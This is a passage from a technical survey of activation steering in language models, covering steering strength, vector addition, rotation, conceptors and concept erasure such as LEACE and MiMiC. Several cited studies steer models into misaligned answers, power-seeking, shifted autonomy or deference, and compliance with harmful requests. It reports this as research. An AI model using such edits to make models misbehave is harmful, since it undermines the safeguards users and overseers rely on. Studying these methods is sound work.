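A vector taken from one layer can be added at another. When Panickssery and colleagues added their layer-13 vectors at other layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the effect was even stronger at some earlier layers but dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information.

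There is less evidence about which token positions to edit. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that editing every position after the prompt limits how large α can be before the text degrades, and that editing a few well-chosen positions would allow a better trade-off between steering strength and text quality, but they did not test this.

### The scale of α

The 15 of Li and colleagues counts standard deviations, whereas the 1 of Panickssery and colleagues multiplies vectors that they had rescaled to a common length across behaviours. A more comparable quantity is the length of the push relative to the typical length of an activation at that layer:

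η = ‖αv‖ / average ‖h‖

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) aims for a ratio of about 0.15 between the length of the push and the length of h. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers stories between calm and stormy weather, searches ratios from 0.05 to 0.5. The toy edit has a higher ratio of 0.66, since the push has length 2 and h has length 3.04.

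One can also build the ratio into the edit. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses

f(h) = h + α‖h‖ v/‖v‖

so that α means the same thing at every layer and in every model. Strictly, this is no longer a translation, because longer activations move further.

Another option is to add v as usual and then shrink or stretch the result to the original length of h:

f(h) = ‖h‖ (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

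In the toy example, rescaling gives (1.95, 2.34) instead of (2.5, 3). The second coordinate falls even though adding v does not change it. In a transformer the effect is subtler. Each attention or MLP block normalises the length of its input before using it, so the next block receives the same input with or without rescaling. But if h + αv is longer than h, every later update is smaller by comparison, and rescaling undoes that. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) points out that if α also varies by token, so that every activation ends at the same angle to v, rescaled addition is exactly a rotation of h. The strongest evidence for preserving length comes from rotation methods. In *Selective Steering* (2026), the edit worked only when length was preserved.

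### Why the effect peaks

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the effect of α in a simplified model that turns an activation directly into token scores. If token z has weights w_z, its score is w_zᵀh, and adding αv raises it by αM_z, where M_z = w_zᵀv. The probability of the token becomes

P_α(z) = P₀(z) exp(αM_z) / Σ P₀(y) exp(αM_y)

where the sum runs over all tokens y. When v is a difference in means, M_z measures how much likelier the token is in contexts that show the concept than in contexts that don't. Suppose a vector for praise acts on a vocabulary of three words:

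| α | "great" (M = 2) | "good" (M = 1) | "table" (M = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Although "good" expresses the concept, its probability rises and then falls as α increases. A token's probability rises only while its M exceeds the average M under the current probabilities, and that average rises with α. As α keeps growing, the probability of the token with the highest M approaches 1, and the model eventually writes nothing else. Intermediate values of α are useful because words unrelated to the concept peak at a smaller α than words that express it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven language models. The position of the peak depends on the context, so no single α is best for every prompt.

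Experiments show a similar rise and fall. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the expression of a personality trait usually peaked at a low or moderate strength, while coherence and relevance kept falling as strength increased. The useful range can be very narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added vectors at 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B to make it misbehave. At α = 1, all 313 answers were coherent but only one was misaligned. At α = 2, 27 answers were misaligned. Only 63 answers were coherent at α = 3, and only 4 at α = 5.

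Some behaviours have no useful range of steering strengths. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits in a model that acts as an agent. As steering strength increased, autonomy and deference strengthened until a sudden collapse, while eagerness to use tools got worse before it got better. For persistence and caution about risk, stronger steering only suppressed the model's habit of asking the user, without any other action replacing it. The paper concludes that a vector's direction matters as well as its size, since α = 3 caused a collapse with the deference vector but not with the autonomy vector. This is weak evidence because the deference vector was nearly three times as long, so size alone could explain the difference.

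### Behaviour against capability

In a November 2026 study, Raj measured how much behavioural change is possible for a fixed loss of ability. Raj used contrastive activation addition on the chat versions of the four models above, with strengths from −2 to 2. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction (more of the behaviour or less). For each, Raj picked the strength with the largest effect that stayed within a budget on three tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (commonsense). A one-point budget meant that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the loss was at most one percentage point on each test. Raj then tested the chosen settings, unchanged, on new questions.

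The chosen edits changed the probability of the relevant answer by an average of 12 percentage points on new questions, the same as on the questions used for selection, while random vectors of equal length had almost no effect. Preserving capabilities was harder, and under the one-point budget 32 of the 56 combinations had no usable strength. Of the other 24, 23 changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within budget. With a three-point budget, 40 of 55 passed both checks, and with five points 43 of 56 did. Some of the failures under the one-point budget may be statistical noise, because with about 1,500 questions per test the confidence interval alone can take up much of the budget.

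The budget limits losses only on what it measures. With the three-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear, because Raj used just 64 problems. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and rose more for edits with a larger η.

Steering worked less reliably on free-form answers than on multiple-choice ones. On a scale of 0 to 4, sycophancy rose as intended, from 1.35 with the vector subtracted to 2.29 with no edit and 2.77 with the vector added. But hallucination rose from 1.86 with no edit to about 2.08 with the vector either added or subtracted. Perhaps either change disturbs the model enough to make it less accurate.

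### Shortening the search

A full search must score the output at every combination of layer and strength. Hundia and colleagues tried to predict good layers from the activations that had already gone into the vector. They project both classes onto the line through their means and compute

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m and s² are the mean and variance of each class along that line. For the toy classes d′ is 2/√2.5, or about 1.26. A high value means that the classes barely overlap.

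The experiments covered five behaviours on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The full search tried 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 runs per behaviour. The table shows how much of the full search's improvement remained when the search was limited to the layers with the highest d′. Each figure is the median over models and behaviours.

| Where the vector came from | Best layer by d′ (5 runs) | Best three layers (15 runs) |
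| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer letter, multiple-choice test | 83% | 97% |
| Average over a written answer | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of a written answer | 33% | 90% |

The shortcut sometimes misses a much better layer. For hallucination in Llama, with vectors from the last prompt token, the best of the three layers scored 0.60 and the best layer overall scored 0.97. The test sets had only 32 to 50 examples, so individual scores are noisy. Still, 15 runs are a good first attempt when 110 are impractical.

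This reduces the work of choosing a layer but not of choosing a strength. If coherence falls steadily as the strength α grows, a binary search can find the α that gives a chosen level of coherence. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this to compare methods at equal coherence, which is fairer than comparing them at equal α.

### Several vectors at once

Adding several vectors at the same layer is still one translation, by α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, but the vectors can interfere. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine of −0.45 between vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone, and 0.46 between casual and empathetic. If all of them have length 1, adding the first pair moves the activation only 0.55 along each direction, and adding the second pair moves it 1.46 along each. If the lengths differ, the longest vector dominates. According to *SYNC* (2026), some researchers average the vectors to avoid the large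 shifts that summing produces. Averaging K vectors is the same as dividing every strength in the sum by K, so it weakens each vector without removing the conflicts. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) instead trains its vectors to be nearly orthogonal.

Steering one behaviour may change others even when their vectors are orthogonal, because the later layers are non-linear. Raj steered each of the seven behaviours and measured the effect on the others. The cosine between two vectors only weakly predicted the direction of the side effect (a rank correlation of 0.29) and gave almost no information about its size.

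Results with real combinations conflict. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), using two vectors together reduced trait expression by at least 15% with every method tried, and spreading the vectors over different layers seemed to make the text less coherent. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that plain addition works reliably for output language, conciseness and compliance with harmful requests if each vector has its own suitable layer and strength. The results may differ because the papers combined different attributes, as a change of language probably interferes less with conciseness than one personality trait does with another.

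### Damage to attention

Steering can make a model overlook information in its prompt. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) describes a model steered towards power-seeking. Given a mathematics problem that stated the price of a pizza, the model responded that the price was missing. The paper examines such failures in query steering, which adds a vector inside attention heads.

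In each head, the current position has a query vector q, and each position it can attend to has a key vector k. The score for position j is qᵀkⱼ/√m, where m is the size of the head, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. Replacing q with q + αr changes the score by αrᵀkⱼ/√m. A softmax ignores any amount added equally to all scores, so only differences matter. The gap between positions a and b changes by

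αrᵀ(kₐ − k_b)/√m

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the price and 20% to everything else. If steering lowers the price's attention score by 2 relative to the rest, the price's share falls to 35%. Luo and colleagues found that attention in real heads is similarly concentrated. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention, and stronger steering took more attention away from those tokens.

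Removing everything from r that changes attention does not fix the problem, because query steering works only by changing attention. Removing the main directions in which keys vary, which together covered just 20% of the variance, eliminated most of the steering effect.

Their method, steering via key-orthogonal projections, blocks only the harmful shifts. They run the unedited model on sample tasks and mark, in each head, the focus tokens that receive 80% of the attention. For pairs of a focus token a and another token b, they average (kₐ − k_b)(kₐ − k_b)ᵀ to get a matrix C. Its leading eigenvectors, enough to cover 90% of its total, become the columns of a matrix U, and the new steering vector is

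r′ = r − UUᵀr

Attention can still move among the focus tokens, or among the others. They apply the correction only to the 20% of heads with the largest rᵀCr/‖r‖², where steering disturbs attention most. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | TruthfulQA | Accepting correction (1–4) | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 46.1 | 1.94 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
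| Contrastive activation addition | 76.8 | 2.79 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Inference-time intervention | 66.8 | 2.60 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 3.22 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| Query steering, key-orthogonal | 65.9 | 3.19 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

The projection keeps nearly all of the steering effect and restores most of the lost ability. It also helps with long prompts. When the model had to find a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens while following a steered formatting rule, it found the fact 88% of the time with the projection, compared with 73% with ordinary query steering and 98% with no edit.

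The older methods can perform better than the table suggests. Luo and colleagues applied them at every layer or to every head and chose strengths only for their steering effect, which reduced contrastive activation addition to chance level on ARC-Challenge. Panickssery and colleagues edited one layer at a modest strength and lost little performance. The comparison with ordinary query steering is fairer because both versions edit every head. The fix does not carry over directly to the residual stream, where an added vector changes queries, keys, values and MLP inputs together.

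## Removing, reflecting and rotating a component

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, whether it already shows the concept strongly or not at all. Another group of edits acts only on the amount of the concept that an activation contains. Let u be a vector of length 1 along the concept's direction, such as a gender direction found by difference-in-means. Any activation splits into a part along u and a remainder h⊥ at right angles to it:

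h = (h·u)u + h⊥

The number h·u measures how far h extends along u. Removal, also called directional ablation, sets this number to zero. Reflection reverses its sign, and rescaling multiplies it by a chosen number s. The last column applies each edit to the toy activation h = (0.5, 3) with u = (1, 0).

| Edit | f(h) | h·u becomes | Toy result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | h − (h·u)u | 0 | (0, 3) |
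| Reflection | h − 2(h·u)u | −h·u | (−0.5, 3) |
| Rescaling | h + (s − 1)(h·u)u | s(h·u) | (1, 3) with s = 2 |

Removal, reflection and rotation are all linear maps. Removal and reflection are rescaling with s = 0 and s = −1, and they add (s − 1)uuᵀh to h. The matrix (s − 1)uuᵀ has rank 1 in both cases, because uuᵀ turns every vector into a multiple of u. The change has length |s − 1| |h·u|, so it depends on the input. For example, removing a gender direction greatly changes activations with a large component along that direction and doesn't change activations orthogonal to it.

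*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes rescaling the steering vector to length 1 as optional, but these formulas give wrong results without it. With the unscaled toy vector v = (2, 0), the removal formula h − (h·v)v gives (−1.5, 3), which overshoots even the reflection.

### Why the origin matters

Gaintseva and colleagues call reflection a "concept switch" because it replaces the component along u with its opposite. In the toy example, reflection doesn't map either class onto the other, because it leaves the source mean at (0, 1) and sends the target mean from (2, 1) to (−2, 1). It also moves h from 1.5 to 2.5 units left of the original target mean.

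Reflection fails here because it flips activations across a line through the origin, while the two class means lie at 0 and 2 along u, with their midpoint at 1. If the data were centred, the means would lie at −1 and 1, and reflection would swap them. Flipping h across the vertical line through the midpoint gives the desired result, (1.5, 3), but that map is affine because it includes a shift. Rescaling also fails because the source mean's first coordinate is zero, so no value of s moves it towards the target.

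Removal is less sensitive to the origin. If u is the direction of the difference in means, removal makes the two class means equal wherever the origin is. A theorem of Belrose and colleagues, which Gaintseva and colleagues restate, implies that no linear predictor can then have lower squared error than a constant guess. A non-linear classifier could still partly distinguish the toy classes, because their vertical variances remain 4 and 1.

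But removal may not produce a neutral activation. The toy source class is centred at zero along u, so if that class came from toxic text, removal would make harmless text look more like toxic text along this direction. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that removal and reflection are the least disruptive affine edits for their purposes when the activations have zero mean and unit covariance. The toy data do not meet these conditions.

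### Projecting out several directions

One removal may not be enough when the direction comes from a probe's weights instead of the difference in means. In the earlier variant of the toy example, where both coordinates have variance 2 and covariance 1 within each class, the probe direction is (4/3, −2/3). Removing it leaves a difference of (0.4, 0.8) between the class means, so a new probe can still partly separate the classes.

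Iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, repeats the process. It trains a probe for an attribute such as gender, removes the probe's direction from all the activations, trains a new probe on what is left, and continues until the probes do no better than chance. If the k directions are at right angles and have length 1, they can form the columns of a matrix Q, and the whole edit is

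f(h) = h − QQᵀh

The result lies in the probes' null space, the set of vectors that have a dot product of zero with every probe direction. The change has rank k.

Removing the directions one at a time gives the same result only if they are at right angles. Removing (1, 0) from the toy activation gives (0, 3), but then removing (1, 1)/√2 gives (−1.5, 1.5), whose first coordinate is nonzero again. The iterative method avoids this because each new probe is trained on activations that no longer vary along the earlier directions.

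Each round removes one dimension. In the two-dimensional example, a second round would delete everything, whereas removing the difference in means equalises the classes in one step and keeps the second coordinate. When the width is several thousand, each round removes a much smaller share of the space, but the deleted directions may also carry information about other concepts.

Null-space projection doesn't require probes. *GGSS* (2026), a method for reducing bias in models that process both images and text, gets its directions from a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of variation in a matrix. *GGSS* projects these directions out of the activation with the same formula, then restores the activation's original length.

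### Conceptors

A projection either keeps a direction whole or deletes it. A conceptor is a matrix that shrinks directions by degree. Suppose x₁ to xₙ are activations from text in a formal style. The conceptor for that style is

R = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where a, the aperture, is a positive number that the researcher chooses. Along an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue λ, C multiplies the activation by λ/(λ + a⁻²). With a = 1, eigenvalues of 9, 1 and 1/9 give factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so C mostly keeps the directions in which formal text has large activations. A larger aperture brings all the factors closer to 1.

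Replacing h with βCh strengthens the style, where the scalar β compensates for the overall shrinkage. Multiplying h by I − C instead can weaken it. This shrinks the style's strongest directions most, like a soft null-space projection. Postmus and Abreu applied conceptors to language models in 2024, and Wehner and colleagues cite their work as an example of representing a concept by something other than a vector.

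For the toy target class, R has rows (8, 2) and (2, 2), which combine the covariance with the effect of the mean. With a = 1 and β = 1, the conceptor sends h to about (0.70, 1.87), which reduces its distance to the target mean from 2.5 to 1.57. Most of that reduction comes from lowering the second coordinate, which neither adding v nor removing u can do. The conceptor barely moves an activation already at the target mean, sending (2, 1) to (1.83, 0.78).

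### Turning an activation without changing its length

Rotation changes an activation's direction but not its length, whereas removal shortens it and addition often lengthens it. The usual argument for rotation is that each transformer block normalises its input, so an activation's direction matters more than its length. Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, also found that activations at the same layer have roughly equal lengths, so *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) treats them as points on a sphere.

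*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* tested both ideas. Activation lengths were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma. The evidence was stronger for the claim about direction. Across seven models, probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity were about as accurate on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes given only the length were close to chance.

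A rotation needs a plane and an angle. The simplest plane is the one containing h and u. If θ is the angle between them and n is h⊥ rescaled to length 1, turning h towards u by an angle φ gives

f(h) = ‖h‖ [cos(θ − φ) u + sin(θ − φ) n]

The toy activation makes an angle of 80.5 degrees with u. Rotating it 30 degrees toward u gives about (1.93, 2.35), close to the (1.95, 2.34) we got by adding v and restoring the length.

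Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, derive the angles that correspond to the other edits. With the length restored, adding αu turns h to the angle whose tangent is ‖h⊥‖/(h·u + α), and removal turns it to exactly 90 degrees. The edits can therefore share one table:

| Edit of h | Result | Length | Angle from u | Distance to target mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0.5, 3) | 3.04 | 80.5° | 2.50 |
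| Removal | (0, 3) | 3.00 | 90.0° | 2.83 |
| Reflection | (−0.5, 3) | 3.04 | 99.5° | 3.20 |
| Adding v | (2.5, 3) | 3.91 | 50.2° | 2.06 |
| Rotation by 30° | (1.93, 2.35) | 3.04 | 50.5° | 1.35 |

Rotation comes closest here because h happens to lie well above the target mean. For the class as a whole, addition has an advantage because it moves the source mean exactly onto the target mean. No rotation about the origin can do this, since rotation preserves length and the two means have lengths 1 and 2.24.

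### Angular Steering

The plane containing h and u changes with every activation, and Vu and Nguyen argue that it may include unrelated features. They use one fixed plane instead. They compute a difference-in-means vector at many points in the model and take as b₁, the first axis, the one most similar to the rest. The second axis, b₂, is the first principal component of all these vectors, after they remove its component along b₁. If p is the projection of h onto the plane, the edit is

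f(h) = h − p + ‖p‖ (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

where θ is now the target angle, the same for every activation. The edit keeps the length of h and leaves its other d − 2 dimensions alone. Turning every activation by the same amount would be a linear map with a change of rank 2. Sending them all to the same angle is non-linear, because it depends on the length of p.

They demonstrated the method on emotion by rotating the activations through a full circle in steps of 10 degrees and having another model rate the text. In the plane for sadness and happiness, the happiness score was low at 0 degrees, rose gradually until 140 and fell between 290 and 310. Asked how it was feeling, the model described itself as numb at 0 degrees and full of joy at 230. This shows smooth control, but the emotion experiments did not compare rotation with addition.

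The test compared rotation with addition on three measures of how often six models refused requests. The two methods tied in 16 of the 18 cases, and rotation was ahead by one or two percentage points in the other two. Ties are expected geometrically, since this test kept both methods in the plane of h and u. In practice, the methods differed in tuning, because rotation needed one angle between 0 and 360 degrees, while addition needed a strength for each layer, with no upper limit.

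The evidence for the fixed plane comes from a separate test of fluency at angles around the whole circle. For Gemma-2-9B, average perplexity was 2.2 in the fixed plane, the same as without steering, and 8.3 in the plane of h and u. Five of the six models showed this pattern, but in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed plane had the higher average. However, the test includes an extreme case for the plane of h and u. At 0 degrees, rotation in that plane turns every activation into ‖h‖u, which erases everything about h except its length. Ordinary addition changes activations far less than that, so the test is weak evidence about whether rotation is more fluent than addition at useful strengths.

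### Householder pseudo-rotation and Spherical Steering

Pham and Nguyen combine reflection with a learned rotation. At each edited layer they train a probe without a constant term, so its boundary passes through the origin. If the probe classifies an activation as untruthful, they reflect it across the boundary (a Householder reflection). The activation and its reflection define a plane, and a small neural network predicts how far to turn the activation in that plane. They edit the five layers whose probes are most accurate.

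You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, need no trained network. They turn h by a fraction t of its angle θ to the difference-in-means direction u:

f(h) = ‖h‖ [sin((1 − t)θ) ĥ + sin(tθ) u] / sin θ

where ĥ is h rescaled to length 1. With t = 0 nothing changes, and with t = 1 the activation points along u. A gate sets t separately for each token from a score that works out to −tanh(κ cos θ), with κ a positive constant. If the score is below a threshold, t is zero. Above it, t grows as the activation points further away from u.

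Both papers tested their methods on TruthfulQA, and both compared them with inference-time intervention. These are the percentages of multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly:

| Rotation method | Model | No edit | Inference-time intervention | Rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Householder | Llama 2 7B | 29.6 | 33.7 | 51.8 |
| Householder | Llama 3 8B | 36.4 | 39.9 | 52.3 |
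| Spherical | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2 | 37.7 | 50.0 |
| Spherical | Qwen2.5 7B | 35.9 | 40.2 | 48.7 |

The gains over no edit fall from 13 to 22 percentage points to between 1.5 and 6.4 points when the models write their own answers. On that test, Householder pseudo-rotation scored 42.3 with Llama 2, against 41.6 for inference-time intervention. Spherical Steering scored 54.6 with Llama 3.1 on a measure that combines truthfulness and informativeness, against 49.7 for contrastive activation addition and 48.2 without an edit. You et al. write that additive methods consistently make written answers worse, but contrastive activation addition improved the score in this last comparison.

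It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from rotation itself. Both methods edit only selected activations, whereas the additive methods change every activation they are applied to. This may also explain why the Householder method barely changed Llama 3's perplexity on Wikipedia text (11.96, against 11.95 without an edit), while inference-time intervention raised it to 17.05. Pham and Nguyen included one useful control, a network trained to predict a different vector to add to each activation. It scored 33.7% on Llama 2 and only 29.3% on Llama 3, so a learned, input-dependent edit is not enough by itself to produce the improvement.

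Reflection alone is not enough either. Without the predicted angle, the Householder method scored 30.1% on Llama 2 and 35.9% on Llama 3, about the same as no edit. This is probably because most activations are nearly at right angles to any one direction. If only 2% of an activation's length lies along u, reflection turns it by 2.3 degrees.

The gate in Spherical Steering has the same weakness as reflection because it measures angles from the origin. With a threshold of zero, it opens only for angles above 90 degrees, so it would stay closed for the toy activation at 80.5 degrees even though that activation belongs to the source class. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the gate stayed mostly closed and rotation had little effect for sentiment in a Llama and a Qwen model. An off-centre origin could be the cause, but nobody tested this by running the rotation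 without the gate.

Yang and colleagues, who had no rotation method of their own, found that untrained methods tended to do worse than trained ones in their comparison. They counted Spherical Steering among the untrained methods.

### Rotation and addition at the same angle

A fair test of whether preserving an activation's length helps has to compare edits that produce the same angle with u. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* brought every activation to the same cosine with u, either by rotating it or by adding as much of u as it needed. The two methods gave activations that pointed in identical directions and differed only in length. At high strengths, rotation made the text much less fluent and reduced MMLU accuracy more than addition did.

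Suppose h starts at right angles to u and the edit raises the cosine between them to 0.7. Addition leaves the rest of the activation intact and makes the total 1.4 times as long. Rotation keeps the total length the same by shrinking the rest to 71% of its original size. Later updates are then larger relative to the remaining original content, which may cause the damage. Lengthening the rotated activations by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 at this cosine and changed the scores for the steered concept by no more than about 2.5 points.

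When the researchers instead added the same amount of u to every activation, restoring the length made little difference. This conflicts with *Selective Steering*'s finding that length matters. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) also provides evidence for rotation. Its safety method defended models against harmful prompts better with a rotation than with a matched additive edit. The evidence against strict length preservation covers more models and controls the angle exactly. However, it comes from only one layer in each model, three-quarters of the way through, and the damage is worst at strengths that many applications would not need.

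## Affine maps that match means and covariances

Reflection and rotation depend on where the origin lies, and nothing in a model's training puts it in a useful place. An affine map, f(h) = Wh + b, avoids this problem because the shift b can compensate for any origin. However, it is hard to choose W and b, which together contain 16.8 million numbers at a width of 4,096. Most of the methods below set a condition that the edited activations must meet, then choose the affine map that meets it while changing the activations least, as measured by the average squared distance between h and f(h).

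### Linear erasure

Linear erasure stops linear predictors from recovering a concept. Let z be 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others. A linear predictor gives each activation h a score wᵀh + c, and a loss function measures how badly the scores fit z. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines activations as linearly guarding a concept if no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant score. This must hold for every convex loss, including squared error and the log loss used to train probes.

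Activations guard a concept, meaning that no linear predictor of the concept beats the best constant score, exactly when the two classes have the same mean. Suppose first that the means are equal. A linear predictor's average score over a class depends only on the class mean, so both classes have the same average score. With a convex loss, the average loss over each class is at least the loss at that score, so giving every activation that score does at least as well as the predictor. Now suppose that the means differ. A small gradient step from the best constant score moves the predictor's weights w along the difference in means and lowers the log loss, so the constant was not optimal.

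Many affine maps equalise the means. Sending every activation to zero does so, but it destroys everything else. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the map that does it with the smallest change:

f(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the activations from both classes together. Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts μ from h. Σ^(−1/2) then whitens the result, rescaling the activations so that they have variance 1 in every direction. P keeps only the part along the difference between the whitened class means, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result from h removes the part that separates the class means.

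With two classes and v for the difference in means, the formula simplifies to

f(h) = h − [vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / vᵀΣ⁻¹v] v

The edit displaces h along v, and the classifier weights Σ⁻¹v determine how far. Yao and colleagues warn against confusing these two directions.

In the toy example, the overall mean is (1, 1). The average variance within the classes is 2.5 in both coordinates, and the gap between the class means adds 1 to the variance of the first, so Σ = diag(3.5, 2.5). Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the whitening cancels out and LEACE sets the first coordinate to 1, halfway between the class means. The activation h = (0.5, 3) becomes (1, 3). Plain removal set the first coordinate to 0, which happens to be the source mean.

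Whitening matters when coordinates are correlated. In the earlier variant, where both coordinates have variance 2 and covariance 1 within each class, LEACE sends h to (2, 3). It replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, 1 + (h₂ − 1)/2, and so keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second predicts. The average squared change is 2.5, compared with 3 for setting the first coordinate to 1 everywhere. LEACE is an oblique projection. Earlier erasure methods used orthogonal projections, which usually change activations more than is needed to equalise the means.

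### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only convex losses, so it does not cover accuracy. After LEACE, the toy classes have the same mean, but their vertical variances are still 4 and 1. If both classes are normally distributed, a linear rule that labels everything above a height of 2.36 as "source" is right 58% of the time. A non-linear rule that applies this label to activations more than 1.36 above or below the mean is right 66% of the time. The guarantee also applies only to the sample used to estimate μ, Σ and P, and the class means may differ slightly on new activations.

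The layers above the edit are a bigger problem because they are non-linear. In the toy example, (h₂ − 1)² still averages 4 for the source class and 1 for the target class after erasure. If the next MLP computes something similar to that square, the class means will differ again one layer later, and a linear predictor can recover the concept there.

Belrose and colleagues therefore erase the concept at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the second, fit LEACE again on what arrives there, and continue upwards. They used this to remove parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from language models and measured how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better:

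| Model | No edit | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL is an older method that has no shift and ignores correlations between coordinates. Erasing random directions did almost no harm, so the experiment is good evidence that these models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because, after LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a rule based only on token frequencies. The edits therefore probably pushed the model toward wrong predictions as well as removing information.

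Preventing a classifier from predicting gender doesn't ensure that its other predictions are free of gender bias. Belrose and colleagues also represented short biographies with BERT, an older Google model, erased gender from the representations, and predicted each person's profession with a linear classifier. They measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier was right. Erasure reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

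Differences can also survive inside groups. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tried to hide whether a patient has a chest tube in a model's representations of chest X-rays, while keeping them useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The two are strongly associated. Suppose that an edit hides the tube within each diagnosis, so that patients with and without tubes have the same mean activation, m₁ if they have a collapsed lung and m₀ if they don't. If a fraction q₁ of the patients with tubes have a collapsed lung, and q₀ of those without, the overall means of the two tube groups differ by

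(q₁ − q₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Since q₁ and q₀ differ, this is zero only if m₁ = m₀, and then the activations linearly guard the diagnosis too. An edit can therefore equalise the means overall or within each diagnosis, but it can't do both without destroying the linear signal for the task. LEACE equalises them overall, and He and colleagues could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They found the same kind of leak in all four models they tested on photographs of faces. Their variant equalises the means within each group instead, and it recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers lost under LEACE. The experiments used image models, but the argument applies to any activations.

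### Moving one class onto the other

Singh and colleagues argue that erasure is often the wrong goal for steering, because a model that can't distinguish toxic text from harmless text may write more toxic text. They leave the target class's activations unchanged and move the source class's activations onto them.

If only the means must match, the map f that changes the source activations least, in mean squared distance, adds the difference in means, v, to each of them. This is because the changes f(h) − h must average v, and the mean squared length of a set of vectors is at least the squared length of their mean, with equality only when all the vectors are the same. The argument holds whether or not f is affine. It justifies difference-in-means steering only by the size of the edit, not by the text that results. It also fixes the strength at 1 and applies only to source activations, whereas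 most people who add the vector tune the strength and edit all activations.

If the covariances must match too, the answer is a map that Singh and colleagues call MiMiC (minimally modified counterfactuals). With subscripts s and t for the source and target classes,

f(h) = μₜ + W(h − μₛ)

W = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2)

A matrix W turns the source covariance Σₛ into WΣₛWᵀ, and substituting the formula for W gives Σₜ. Other matrices also produce Σₜ. In the toy example, both diag(2, ½) and diag(−2, ½) do, but the second also flips the cloud from left to right, which moves activations further than necessary. The formula gives diag(2, ½), which doesn't flip or rotate the cloud.

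The source class has standard deviations of 1 and 2, so h = (0.5, 3) lies half a standard deviation to the right of the source mean and one standard deviation above it. MiMiC moves h to the same relative position in the target class, which has mean (2, 1) and standard deviations of 2 and 1. This puts h at (3, 2), one unit to the right of the target mean and one unit above it. The shift by v gives (2.5, 3), which is two standard deviations above the target mean instead of one. MiMiC fits the target class better but makes a larger edit, with an average squared change of 6 instead of 4.

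Optimal transport is the much older problem of rearranging one distribution into another while moving the mass as little as possible. For two Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions), with squared distance as the cost, the best map is MiMiC. When the two covariances are equal, W becomes the identity and only the shift by v remains, so adding a steering vector is optimal transport between classes that differ only in their means. If the activations aren't Gaussian, MiMiC still matches the means and covariances, but finer differences in shape can remain.

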